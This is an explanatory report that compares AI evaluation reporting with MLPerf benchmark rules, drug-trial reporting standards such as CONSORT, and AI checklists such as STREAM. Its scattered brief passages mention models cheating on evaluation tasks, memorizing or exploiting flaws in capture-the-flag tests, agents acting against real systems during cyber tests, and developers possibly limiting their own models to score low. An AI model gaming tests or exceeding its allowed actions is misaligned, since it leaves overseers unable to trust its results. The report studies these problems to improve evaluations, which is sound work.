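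## MLPerf: separate divisions for fixed and free configurations

Unlike a database, which either records a deposit correctly or fails the TPC's test, an AI model can run much faster with only slightly worse answers, for example when a company stores its weights at lower precision. MLPerf Inference, a benchmark that measures how fast hardware and software run a trained model, therefore also has to control the quality of the answers. MLCommons, a consortium with over 125 members and affiliates, runs the benchmark and aims to publish new results twice a year.

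MLPerf scores systems on speed but requires a minimum accuracy. In many of the tests, that minimum is 99% or 99.9% of a target accuracy. If the target is 80% and the threshold is 99%, a system qualifies with 79.2%. A system that reaches 85% gets no credit for the extra accuracy, so companies have a reason to trade any surplus for speed.

### How a test runs

Every company uses the same load generator, a program that sends requests to the system in one of four patterns and times the responses. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) gives the measure for each pattern.

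| Pattern | How requests arrive | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | All at once | Requests completed per second |
| Server | At random intervals, as from many users | Requests per second the system can handle within a time limit |
| Single stream | One at a time, each after the last answer | Time within which 90% of answers arrive |
| Multi-stream | In groups, each after the last group is done | Time within which 99% of groups are done |

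DeepSeek-R1 became the benchmark's first reasoning model in 2025. The test prompts for the model come from five datasets covering mathematics, general questions and programming, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*. For the server pattern, MLCommons limits 99th-percentile latency to 2 seconds for the first token and 80 milliseconds for each later one. A 2,000-token reply at both limits would take about 2 minutes 42 seconds.

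A reasoning model can also finish sooner by reasoning less, but companies would gain little from this in the main division. They all run the same model on the same prompts, and the score for language models measures tokens per second rather than answers per second. Cutting replies short would also tend to lower accuracy.

The test for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fixes the amount of reasoning more explicitly. MLCommons (2026) measures speed on summaries of medical articles, at low reasoning effort and with at most 10,240 output tokens. It checks accuracy on other tasks, where a system must score at least 82.92% on AIME 2024, 74.95% on GPQA-Diamond and 84.68% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. To reduce noise, it repeats each AIME question eight times, each GPQA-Diamond question five times and each LiveCodeBench question three times. The published speed therefore doesn't measure how fast the system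 solves AIME problems.

### Closed and open divisions

Companies may rewrite the software that runs the model, but in the closed division they must use the same model as MLCommons' reference version. They may lower its numerical precision. Embedded Computing Design's *MLPerf* explains that they may not retrain it, prune it (remove some of its weights), cache results or adapt it to the test data.

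The open division allows a different model or retraining, and MLCommons' *Submission Rules* set no minimum accuracy for it. MLCommons publishes results for the two divisions in separate tables. A third table covers tests of data center systems in which requests arrive over a network.

SPEC publishes a peak score only alongside a base score for the same machine, but a company can submit to MLPerf's open division alone. AMD did this in 2025 with results using a 4-bit number format on its MI355X chip. AMD wrote that these results "fully satisfied all the same rules and requirements as closed submissions". That may well be true, but MLCommons does not require the same automated checks for open submissions, so readers have to rely on AMD's statement for part of this claim.

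### Availability categories

Each result also has a label that shows whether customers can get the system. Under its 2024 general rules, MLCommons counts a system as available if customers can buy or rent all the components that substantially affect its speed. The company must also have a price for it and at least one outside customer. A system does not qualify if new customers still need "early access" approval.

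A preview system is one that the company commits to entering as available in the next round or the first round at least 140 days later, whichever is later. For example, if a company enters a preview system on August 1 and the next deadlines are December 1 and March 1, it has until March 1, because December 1 is only 122 days away. The available system must be at least as fast as the preview system, allowing for noise. Otherwise MLCommons marks the preview result as invalid.

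The remaining category is "research, development or internal" (RDI), which has no such deadline. A company could use it for a product it is about to launch, to avoid the preview commitment. MLCommons discourages this by making the company wait until the round after next or for 221 days, whichever is longer, before it can enter the same components in the available category.

### Compliance runs

MLPerf's first inference rules (2019) banned software that detects the benchmark or exploits knowledge of its inputs. Companies now have to make extra runs to check for such software.

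One run saves a random sample of answers during the timed test and compares them with the answers from the accuracy test. This detects systems that are less accurate when they are being timed. Another run checks for caching by comparing the system's speed on different inputs with its speed on repeated ones. If a system took 10 seconds to classify 1,000 different images but 4 seconds to classify one image 1,000 times, it would probably be reusing its earlier answer. A third run changes the random seed that determines the order of requests. If the system slows down, the company may have tuned it to the official seed, which MLCommons releases only a week before the deadline.

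The 2024 rules required all three runs only for the image classification test. They required none for the tests of the language model GPT-J and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

### Review and audits

Like SPEC, MLCommons relies on competitors to review results. Every company that enters a round must review at least one other entry. To object, a company cites the rule and the lines of code that break it. If the review committee cannot agree, each company that entered gets one vote, even on objections to its own entry. A random number generator can break a tie if no neutral chair is able and willing to do so. The committee may ask for a fix, move an entry to the open division or have it withdrawn. It may let an error pass if the error changes performance by less than 2%.

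The committee's deliberations are confidential, so the public cannot see which results competitors challenged. In the sample schedule, companies receive a summary of everyone's results on the day of the deadline and can still withdraw their own 19 days later. A company that sees it has lost can therefore withdraw its results without readers knowing, much as developers could withdraw weak models from Arena. Withdrawals do not raise anyone's score, but they mean that the published entries may not include everything companies tried.

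Auditors also examine some of the systems in the available category. Jiang's guidelines call for a session of at least four hours, and several days for slow systems. The auditor checks that the hardware and software match the company's description, then chooses tests to repeat. By convention, the new result should be within 2% of the original.

Jiang also describes a check for caching in which the auditor asks the company to damage the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. The answers should get worse while the speed stays about the same. If the answers stay good, the system is not computing them with the model. To show that an optimization is not specific to the benchmark, the company can apply it to another model or to the same model with different dimensions.

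Any member can object to a result after publication, but the rules for these objections cover errors whose correction would reduce performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection, and they can appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest. MLCommons' results page, *MLPerf Inference*, links to a public log of changed or invalidated results.

### Which results companies may compare

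MLCommons owns the MLPerf trademark and uses it to control advertising. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to compare results only if they come from the same test and pattern and from versions that MLCommons lists as compatible. Companies must point out any difference in division, availability or number of chips. A company that compares an open result with a closed one must also list every way the open result would break the closed division's rules.

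A company may publish a result that MLCommons has not reviewed, but must write "unverified" next to the score. Violators have three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also criticize them publicly, bar them from future rounds or permanently mark their results as non-compliant.

Even a properly labelled comparison can make a product look better than it is. NVIDIA advertised that its Blackwell Ultra chips ran DeepSeek-R1 about five times as fast as its older Hopper chips. It disclosed in footnotes that MLCommons did not verify the Hopper results and that speed per chip is not an official MLPerf measure. The reviewed Blackwell Ultra results are fairly reliable, but the "five times" depends just as much on the Hopper results, and NVIDIA had little reason to tune the older system as thoroughly.

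### The September 2026 round

MLCommons published the latest MLPerf Inference results, version 6.1, on September 16, 2026, with a record 30 organizations taking part. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), one new test covers a whole system that searches a collection of documents and writes an answer. Its reference version uses five models. Another new test runs a coding agent on a small local machine and measures its accuracy and speed separately.

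Two interactive tests now also allow speculative decoding, a technique that predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. Any speedup in these tests since the previous round may therefore come from the rule change.

HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD chips came first on DeepSeek-R1 in both the offline and server scenarios. NVIDIA's GB300 and GB200 entries had 288 chips, so AMD's first place does not show that each of its chips is faster. NVIDIA improved some results by up to 1.6 times since the previous round through software alone.

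The closed division thus lets companies choose the size of the system and which tests to enter, and they publicize the results that suit them. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found the results of the April round only partly comparable for this reason. A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, removes one of these choices. According to CoreWeave, a cloud company that took part, the benchmark scores the whole curve of total output against response speed instead of a single point.

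### Two tables for AI evaluations

MLPerf's closed division fixes the model and lets the equipment vary. An evaluator comparing models needs a table in which only the model varies, and the tasks, scaffold, token budget and scoring stay the same. A second table could report best-effort results and list how each configuration differs from the standard one. Separate tables would have made journalists less likely to compare GPT-6 Astra's best-effort score on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score.

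MLCommons checks open entries less strictly, which is reasonable if buyers rely mainly on the closed table. For dangerous capabilities, the best-effort result matters more, so it should be checked at least as strictly as the standard result. Rankings in the best-effort table would also mean little, because a higher place could reflect a larger budget or a more skilled team.

Evaluators could use an accuracy condition to check a host before they start. In the August 2025 comparison of gpt-oss-120b hosts, the best median score on AIME was 93.3%. Microsoft Azure, at 80%, would have failed a threshold set at 99% of that score, or about 92.4%. The evaluator would have had a reason to look for the ignored effort setting. Evaluators could also fix a success rate, such as 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and compare what each model costs to reach it. This would show which models make attacks cheap,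 although a model that never reached 50% would have no score.

MLPerf's availability labels also suit AI model evaluations. The December 2024 version of o3 could have been a preview entry. OpenAI released o3 soon enough to meet MLPerf's deadline, but the released model's lower scores would have made the preview result invalid. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick would have been an RDI entry.

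The GPT-6.2 Astra variant without biological safeguards would also be labelled RDI. Its score would count as a full result, unlike a SPEC "estimate", but the label would show that readers cannot get the system. AI evaluators would need finer labels, however, because RDI would cover both an unfinished model and one that a company withholds as dangerous. They would also need labels for models that only approved users can reach and for models that a company has withdrawn.

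The 2% tolerance in MLPerf audits would be too strict for most AI evaluations, given how much scores vary between repeats. But the idea of damaging the model to expose caching has a close equivalent in capture-the-flag tasks. An evaluator could change the hidden string and run the test again. A model that submits the old string has memorized it or found a leaked copy. The evaluator could also repair every known weakness in the target system, so that the intended attack no longer works. If a run still passes, the model has either found a new way in or exploited a flaw in the test, and the evaluator should be able to tell which from the transcript.

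## Clinical trials: reporting the treatment as given

How well a drug works in a trial depends on the dose, how quickly doctors raise it, what the comparison group receives and whether patients take it. In an AI evaluation, the token budget resembles a dose, a baseline model resembles a comparison drug, and a host that ignores the requested reasoning effort resembles a patient who skips pills. The company that makes a drug often pays for the trial and chooses these conditions, much as an AI developer does when it tests its own model.

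### Antipsychotics and the company that paid

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Drug companies helped fund 33 of them. Two physicians read the abstracts of 30 of these, with the drug names and doses masked, and judged which drug each abstract favored. They found that 27 favored the sponsor's drug. For several pairs of drugs, both makers had run trials, and 18 of those 21 reports favored the sponsor's drug, so which drug looked better usually depended on which company had paid for the trial.

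Two of the researchers then read the full reports, this time knowing the sponsors, and looked for choices that could have biased the results. Many of the choices they found concerned doses.

| Drug | Dose in some of the trials | Why it was a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Risperidone | Up to 10 or 12 mg a day | Above about 8 mg, side effects increase without extra benefit |
| Olanzapine | At most 15 mg a day | Excludes the most effective dose, 20 mg |
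| Clozapine | Under 400 mg a day on average | Doses of 600 to 900 mg had worked in patients whom other drugs had not helped |

The maker of risperidone used 2 to 6 mg a day in its own trials, while its competitors consistently used higher doses of the drug in theirs. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone or clozapine in steps, but not the dose of olanzapine. In a short trial, a slow increase leaves less time at the full dose, although a fast one may cause more side effects. The choice of patients could also bias a result. Risperidone had been on sale for over five years when some of its rivals arrived, so a trial could enroll patients whom risperidone had already failed to help, and few reports stated whether the researchers had excluded them. A benchmark built from questions that one model got wrong is biased against that model in the same way.

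Heres and colleagues stress that they could not prove any of these choices changed a result. Proving it would require repeating a trial without the suspected flaw. They considered most of the flaws subtle and rated many of the company trials as better run than the independent ones.

Doses also differ in trials that no company paid for. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics* (Johnsen and Jørgensen, 2008) lists the doses in CATIE, a large, independently funded US trial. Patients on olanzapine took 2.0 times the standard daily dose for that drug, while patients on risperidone took 0.8 times the standard for theirs. Patients stayed on olanzapine longer. The comparison may still have been fair to risperidone, because its dose was 3.9 mg, almost exactly the 4 mg that Heres and colleagues call advisable. Giving two drugs at the same multiple of their standard doses is not always fair,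 and equal token budgets may likewise not suit two models equally well.

### Conflicting evidence from statins

Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, studied 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. Among the 95 that companies funded, the odds of a result favoring the test drug (the statin, or the newer of two statins) were about 20 times as high when its maker funded the trial as when another company did. If results favored the test drug in 20% of the trials that other companies funded, an odds ratio of 20 would raise that share to 83% in the trials its maker funded. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 93), but even an odds ratio of 4.4 would raise 20% to 52%.

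Bero and colleagues offer unequal doses as one explanation. They cite a review of 42 statin trials, almost all of which compared non-equivalent doses. Companies may also be more likely to publish trials that favor their own drugs.

Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, reached a different conclusion. They combined 183 statin trials in a statistical model that treats each dose of each drug as a separate treatment. With doses separated this way, company-funded and independent trials gave similar results. The change in LDL ("bad") cholesterol differed by only 1.77 mg/dL on average, although the 95% interval, from −11.12 to 7.66, is wide enough to include a modest bias. Statins are also a favorable case, because laboratories measure cholesterol objectively and doctors know well how the effect rises with the dose.

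A company that compares a high dose of its own statin with a low dose of a rival's may measure both effects accurately and still make its own drug look better than it is. An AI evaluator could do the same by giving one model 10 million tokens and another 1 million. Each score would be correct for its configuration, but readers could learn little about the models from the gap between them.

More recent evidence on antipsychotics is mixed. Leucht, Siafis and colleagues (2024), in *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs*, found no advantage for sponsors' drugs in overall symptoms in blinded trials, where patients and doctors did not know who was taking which drug. Sponsors' drugs did slightly better on some other measures, such as how many patients needed medicine for movement problems. But the team included trials that fixed the dose in advance only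 if the dose was in the range experts recommend, which would have removed some of the comparisons that Heres and colleagues had criticized.

A sponsor can also avoid comparing its drug with a strong competitor. Dunn, Mandl and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations*, looked at drug trials for children with conditions such as epilepsy and depression. Only 8% of the industry-funded trials compared the drug with another drug, against 17% of the rest. Most trials used a placebo or no comparison drug.

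### Describing what patients received

CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomized trials, first published in 1996. The latest version, published in the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), has 30 items. Under item 13, trial reports should describe the "Intervention and comparator with sufficient details to allow replication". Under item 24a, they should also describe the "Intervention and comparator as they were actually administered", including who delivered them and how well participants kept to the plan.

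A report that satisfies item 13 can still mislead if it omits the information required by item 24a. For gpt-oss-120b on Microsoft Azure in August 2025, "high reasoning effort" would have described the planned setting, but the model ran at medium effort. Evaluators need the logs to report the settings the model actually ran with.

Trial reports often leave out basic details, even for drugs. *Better reporting of interventions* (Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) cites an analysis of 262 chemotherapy trials in which only 11% of the reports described the treatment completely and 16% did not mention how patients took the drug. Treatments such as exercise or counselling are harder to describe. *Poor description of non pharmacological interventions* examined 137 of them and found adequate descriptions of 53, or 39%. The share rose to 59% after the researchers emailed the trial authors with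 questions, which still left 41% without enough detail for a reader to repeat the treatment.

Hoffmann and colleagues responded with TIDieR, a 12-item checklist that expands CONSORT's item on the treatment. It covers the materials and procedures, who provided the treatment, where, when and how much, and whether the providers tailored it to individuals or modified it during the study. The last two items cover how the researchers planned to check that providers delivered the treatment as intended, and how closely the providers did so. Most of these items also apply to AI evaluations. Prompts and tools are materials, the token budget is "how much", and adjusting a scaffold for one model is tailoring.

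TIDieR recommends the same detail for the comparison group, and Hoffmann and colleagues reject "usual care" as a description. "Standard scaffold" is just as uninformative in an AI report.

### Registered and switched outcomes

A full description of the treatment doesn't stop researchers from choosing which results to report. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is

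1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Researchers who report only that outcome will seem to have found an effect. To prevent this, many countries require researchers to register a trial and its planned outcomes in a public, time-stamped database before the trial starts.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether researchers keep to these lists. They compared the reports of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the original protocols or registry entries. The outcomes did not match in 58 trials. The trial researchers correctly reported 74 of the 97 primary outcomes. They left out 45% of the 818 secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones without saying so, an average of more than five per trial.

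CONSORT allows changes if researchers declare them, and Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct. They did not judge whether undeclared changes altered a trial's conclusions, so 58 out of 67 is a count of poorly reported trials, not of wrong results. But they cite an earlier review in which switching favored statistically significant outcomes in half of the trials examined.

They wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. Registration had not prevented the switching, but nobody outside the trials could have counted the changes without it.

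AI evaluators could register the tasks, configuration, number of runs and scoring rule before they see any results. There was no standard rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated, so METR could have reported GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon as 11 hours or as over 270 hours. Evaluators often discover a broken tool only after the first runs, so a registered plan should let them fix it and declare the change.

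### What to do with interrupted runs

Patients often stop taking a trial drug before the trial ends. Researchers can then either analyze only the patients who stayed or carry forward the last measurement of each patient who stopped. Heres and colleagues warn that authors may present whichever analysis suits them.

In 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and companies, adopted a guideline that addresses this problem, called E9(R1). Researchers who follow it define the estimand, the exact effect they want to measure, before they choose an analysis. An estimand specifies the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the summary figure (such as a difference in averages), and how to handle "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment begins that affect the outcome or its meaning, such as stopping the drug. The guideline describes five ways to handle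 them, and the table shows how these apply to AI.

| Strategy | In a drug trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final outcome even if the patient stopped the drug | Use the final result even if a safeguard passed the run to a weaker model |
| Composite | Count stopping as a failure | Count a refusal as a failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if the patient had continued | Estimate the result if the model had not refused |
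| While on treatment | Use the outcome up to the point of stopping | Count the steps the model finished before time ran out |
| Principal stratum | Consider only patients who would not stop | Consider only tasks the model would not refuse |

Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on each of 100 hacking tasks. The model succeeds at 40 tasks, fails at 30, refuses 15 and runs out of time on 10. The evaluator's server crashes during the other 5.

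The crashes are missing data, which E9(R1) treats separately from intercurrent events, and the evaluator should repeat those runs. However, if the model caused a crash by using up the memory, the crash may be evidence about the model. If the evaluator can't repeat the crashed runs, 95 runs remain.

To describe what the released product does within the time limit, the evaluator should count refusals and timeouts as failures, which gives a score of 40/95, or 42%. To describe the model's capability, the evaluator needs to know how many of the 15 refused tasks the model would have solved. Dropping those tasks gives 40/80, or 50%, but assumes that the model would have solved them as often as the others. If it would have failed them all, the score would be 42%, and if it would have solved them all, 55/95, or 58%. The evaluator could find out by running the 15 tasks on a version without safeguards.

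Dropping the timeouts as well would give 40/70, or 57%. That would probably be too high, because hard tasks are more likely to run out of time. An evaluator who counted the other 60 runs as failures, including crashes, would report 40%. The same 100 runs can produce four different scores, from 40% to 57%, so the evaluator should choose the rule in advance.

### Whether the checklists worked

CONSORT seems to have helped somewhat. Turner, Moher and colleagues (2011), in *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting*, describe a 2006 review that linked CONSORT's use to better reporting, though some of the underlying studies were weak. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* compares reports of trials of a type of dietary fiber from before 2010, when CONSORT was updated, with later ones. Reporting improved significantly on 15 of 36 items, many of them about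 randomization, and changed little on the rest. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that CONSORT caused the improvement. Many reports remain incomplete. In *Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials*, reviewers judged only 62 of 117 trials on acid reflux and hiatus hernia adequately reported.

Descriptions of the treatment itself have improved less. *Description of complex interventions* (Candy, Vickerstaff and colleagues, 2018) used eight key details to score reports of programs that help patients keep to their treatment. The average score was 5.71 for trials from 2002 to 2007 and 5.87 for trials from 2010 to 2015, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of reports that mentioned a manual or protocol rose from 29% to 56%. But in the later period, 34% still did not describe what the comparison group received, and only 28% mentioned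 a check on whether providers had followed the plan. Most of these trials came out too early to benefit from TIDieR, so the study mainly tests the effect of an earlier extension of CONSORT.

Candy and colleagues found no significant difference between journals that now require a reporting checklist and those that don't. All five journals in COMPare endorsed CONSORT, but a journal can endorse a checklist without checking whether authors follow it. The checklists that NIST and others are writing for AI evaluations will probably have as little effect unless someone compares the completed checklists with the logs.

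### When the sponsor prefers a low score

Hardware companies gain from high scores, but a developer that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities may gain from a low one. A result below a threshold in its safety framework can let it release the model sooner or with fewer safeguards. But a high hacking score can attract security customers, and a developer that overlooks a danger risks its reputation. The incentive to score low also doesn't prove that any developer has acted on it. Still, a result can be biased without bad intent, and Heres and colleagues did not accuse the drug companies of trying to mislead anyone.

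The closest parallel is underdosing in drug trials, where a company has a reason to give its rival's product at too low a dose. An AI developer testing for danger has a reason to limit its own model in a similar way, which it could do with a small token budget, low reasoning effort or a basic scaffold. Each of these choices might look as ordinary as a 15 mg cap on olanzapine. Reporting the dose exposes the problem only if readers know what an adequate dose is. Psychiatrists can look up olanzapine in a treatment guideline, which recommends 10 to 30 mg a day. AI evaluators have no such reference yet, although AISI's planned minimum informative budgets could become one.

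Too few runs can hide a danger as well, just as a small trial can miss a rare side effect. If a model fails in all n independent runs at a task, the highest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails every run, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% after 10 runs, or 3% after 100. Reporting that "the model never succeeded" therefore means little without the number of runs.

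A company's trial report can also leave out side effects. Heres and colleagues found reports that gave favorable results in detail and unfavorable ones in a brief sentence at the end, or not at all. Some reports on olanzapine lacked information about weight gain, one of its best-known side effects. CONSORT now requires researchers to report how they looked for harms and "All harms or unintended events in each group". An AI evaluator following that rule would report any run in which an agent acted against a real system, as some agents did in AISI's cyber tests, even if the evaluation was meant to measure something else.

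Claims that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one need particular care. In medicine, non-inferiority trials aim to show that one drug is no worse than another, and their results depend on how large a difference the researchers will accept. Heres and colleagues criticized two trials that would have accepted a drug with little more than 60% of its rival's effect. Careless work also helps the sponsor of such a trial, because two drugs look more alike than they are when patients skip their pills or the measurements are noisy. Broken tools and low token limits can likewise make a strong model look no better than a weak one.

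Heres and colleagues suggest asking the rival company to recommend the dose of its own drug, since it knows the drug best and wants it to do well. This would work for ordinary comparisons between AI models if each developer recommended settings for its own model within a shared budget. In a test for a dangerous capability, the developer may not want its model to do well, so the choice of settings should go to someone who gains from finding the capability, such as an outside team paid to find it.

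The evaluator can also borrow a check from drug trials, which sometimes include a treatment already known to work. If that treatment shows no benefit, the trial could not have detected a benefit from the new drug either. An AI evaluator could run an older model, one with a well-established score, on the same tasks and in the same configuration as the new model. If the older model falls far short of its established score, a low score for the new model is not evidence of safety.

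## Reporting standards for AI evaluations: STREAM, NIST and the evaluators' own rules

Several groups have written checklists for reports of AI evaluations, although none yet has the standing that CONSORT has in medicine. STREAM, one of the most detailed, covers model reports (also called system cards), in which developers present their safety tests when they release a model.

### How STREAM works

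McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the first version of *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025. They work independently or at METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the policy research group GovAI, and consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies.

This version of STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories and applies only to benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. National security experts have long studied this kind of misuse, and there seems to be more agreement than in most fields about which abilities would be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to hacking would be fairly simple.

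| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the model answered |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the developer tested |
| Performance | 3 | How uncertain the scores are |
| Baselines | 5 | How human experts did on the test |
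| Interpretation | 5 | How long the safety team had to consider the results before release |

A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each one where it provides only a stated minimum. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so normally no more than 23 apply to one evaluation. Information counts only if it appears in the model report itself, so a developer that leaves out the human baseline gets no credit for it, even if the benchmark's original paper includes the figure.

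The points measure how completely a developer reports an evaluation, so a badly designed test can still earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

### What STREAM requires on configuration

The developer must identify the versions it tested and state whether any was identical to the released model. If none was, then to earn the full point it must also estimate how the tested versions' abilities differ from the released model's.

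The developer must also list the safeguards that were active in each evaluation and state whether testers tried to get past them. To earn the full point, it must describe how much effort the testers put in or explain why they did not try. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards. Removing safeguards does not always raise a model's score. They cite an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better on two evaluations, possibly because the training that removed refusals from the other version also made it less capable.

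The remaining elicitation criterion covers most of the inference configuration. For half a point, the developer must briefly describe the prompts, tools, scaffold and sampling strategy, such as whether it picked the best of several answers. If the scaffold is open-source, its name is enough. For the full point, the developer must also give the token or time limit and the temperature. Under a separate criterion on uncertainty, the developer can also earn half a point without reporting the number of runs.

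If someone added up the points, a report that omits the token limit, temperature and number of runs would lose only one point out of 23. Yet the token limit alone can decide whether a model solves a task. The individual criteria are therefore more useful than a total to readers who care about configuration.

The elicitation criteria do not mention reasoning effort, routers or the serving stack. The serving stack may matter less when a developer tests a model on its own servers, but outside evaluators often have to use servers run by someone else. Omitting reasoning effort is more serious, because a token limit sets only a maximum and models often use a small part of it.

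McCaslin and colleagues also wrote sample text about an invented model to show what good reporting looks like. In one table, the model scores 47.3% with standard settings, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and then 63.7% with a larger budget and the best of five answers. The last step changes two settings at once, so readers cannot tell which one raised the score. The sample text also describes choosing the answer with the highest grade, which a novice without the answer key could not do. A developer could follow this example and still leave readers unsure what help a real user would get.

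### Three model reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, which Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also helped write. The developers published these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what they chose to disclose, not whether they broke a rule. The paper chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little to compare.

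Two analysts independently assessed most of the evaluations. All three authors then settled disagreements and sent their judgments to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were satisfied in full by at least one report, and another 8 only in part. No report satisfied the remaining 7.

Individual evaluations scored lower than this combined figure. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-reported evaluation met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. All three developers used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

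The reports' main omission on configuration was elicitation. They gave some basic information about how the developers ran their tests, but none gave the full details that STREAM requires. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have wanted to avoid helping attackers or to protect commercially valuable methods. Beyond configuration, they highlight that no report included an example question or stated clearly what results would have changed its conclusions, although Anthropic did give thresholds for individual benchmarks.

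OpenAI disclosed one important choice about the virology test but did not explain how it might affect the result. It had asked o3 to pick a single answer to each question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. SecureBio later tested both models using its recommended format, in which a model must identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden o3's improvement over o1, though OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

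The same difference in format complicates comparisons between models and people. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests. However, the experts took the virology test in the harder format, while Gemini took it in the easier one.

These findings come from three reports that are well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. They also acknowledge that others might score some criteria differently.

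### Which settings the other texts cover

At least four other texts set out what evaluators should record. NIST released its draft, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It does not appear to have published a final version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft in July, when it published its own guide. That guide advises outside evaluators on tests that software can grade, and leaves most agent-specific matters to other documents. OpenAI ended its May 2026 article on third-party evaluations with a list of details to report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test models, has a standard called AEF-1, which SecureBio helped to write and now follows.

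The table shows which settings each text names. The NIST column is based on published comments and news coverage, and the AEF-1 column on SecureBio's account of how it applies the standard. A dash means the text or its description does not name the setting.

| Setting | STREAM | NIST draft | Network's guide | OpenAI's list | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | – | Yes, as a cost issue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
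| Token budget | For full credit | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Scaffold | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Routing | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sampling settings | For full credit | As a source of variation | Yes | – | – |
| Serving stack | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Number of runs | For full credit | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Safeguards | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An evaluator who followed all five texts would record everything except routing. A careful evaluator might include the router when describing the tested system, but none of the texts gives a reason to log which model answered each request. This omission matters for systems such as GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

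Only the network's guide lists the company that served the model, and any known details of how it did so, as information to report. It also describes a quick test for a faulty host, which is to run a few questions first and compare the results with published scores. This test would be less useful for a new model if the only published scores came from a developer with a reason to report low ones.

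OpenAI gives the fullest list of budget items to report: turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time, cost and, where applicable, expected cost per success. For a test of maximum capability, it also asks for the tokens, time and money the model actually used. This comes closest to CONSORT's distinction between the planned treatment and the treatment patients received. OpenAI does not mention temperature or the host, and it lists "the model" without asking for an exact checkpoint.

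NIST's draft covers agents in some depth, including scaffolds, limits on tokens, time and cost, and rules for when to stop an open-ended task, according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). The Box Commons, which promotes the certification of AI agents, criticizes the draft for treating an evaluation as a single event and not explaining when to repeat it. This gap matters for hosted models because their safeguards and routing can change within weeks. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft describes internet access as an especially important setting, because a model may find the answers online.

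### How many runs to require

The draft also discusses the number of trials per question. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that NIST treats this mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and runs each task five times in its own work.

The Princeton researchers argue that accuracy does not show whether a model is reliable. A company can avoid giving an agent the tasks it always fails, but it cannot plan around an agent that fails different tasks on each run. The researchers tested 14 models and found that accuracy had risen steadily from early 2024 to late 2025, while their combined measure of reliability had barely improved. They call these findings preliminary because they used a small number of benchmarks.

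They also propose that evaluators reword the instructions, change data formats and simulate faults such as failed requests. Each of these adds a setting to report. NIST's draft already suggests publishing results for individual questions, and the Princeton comment also calls for reporting the variation between runs.

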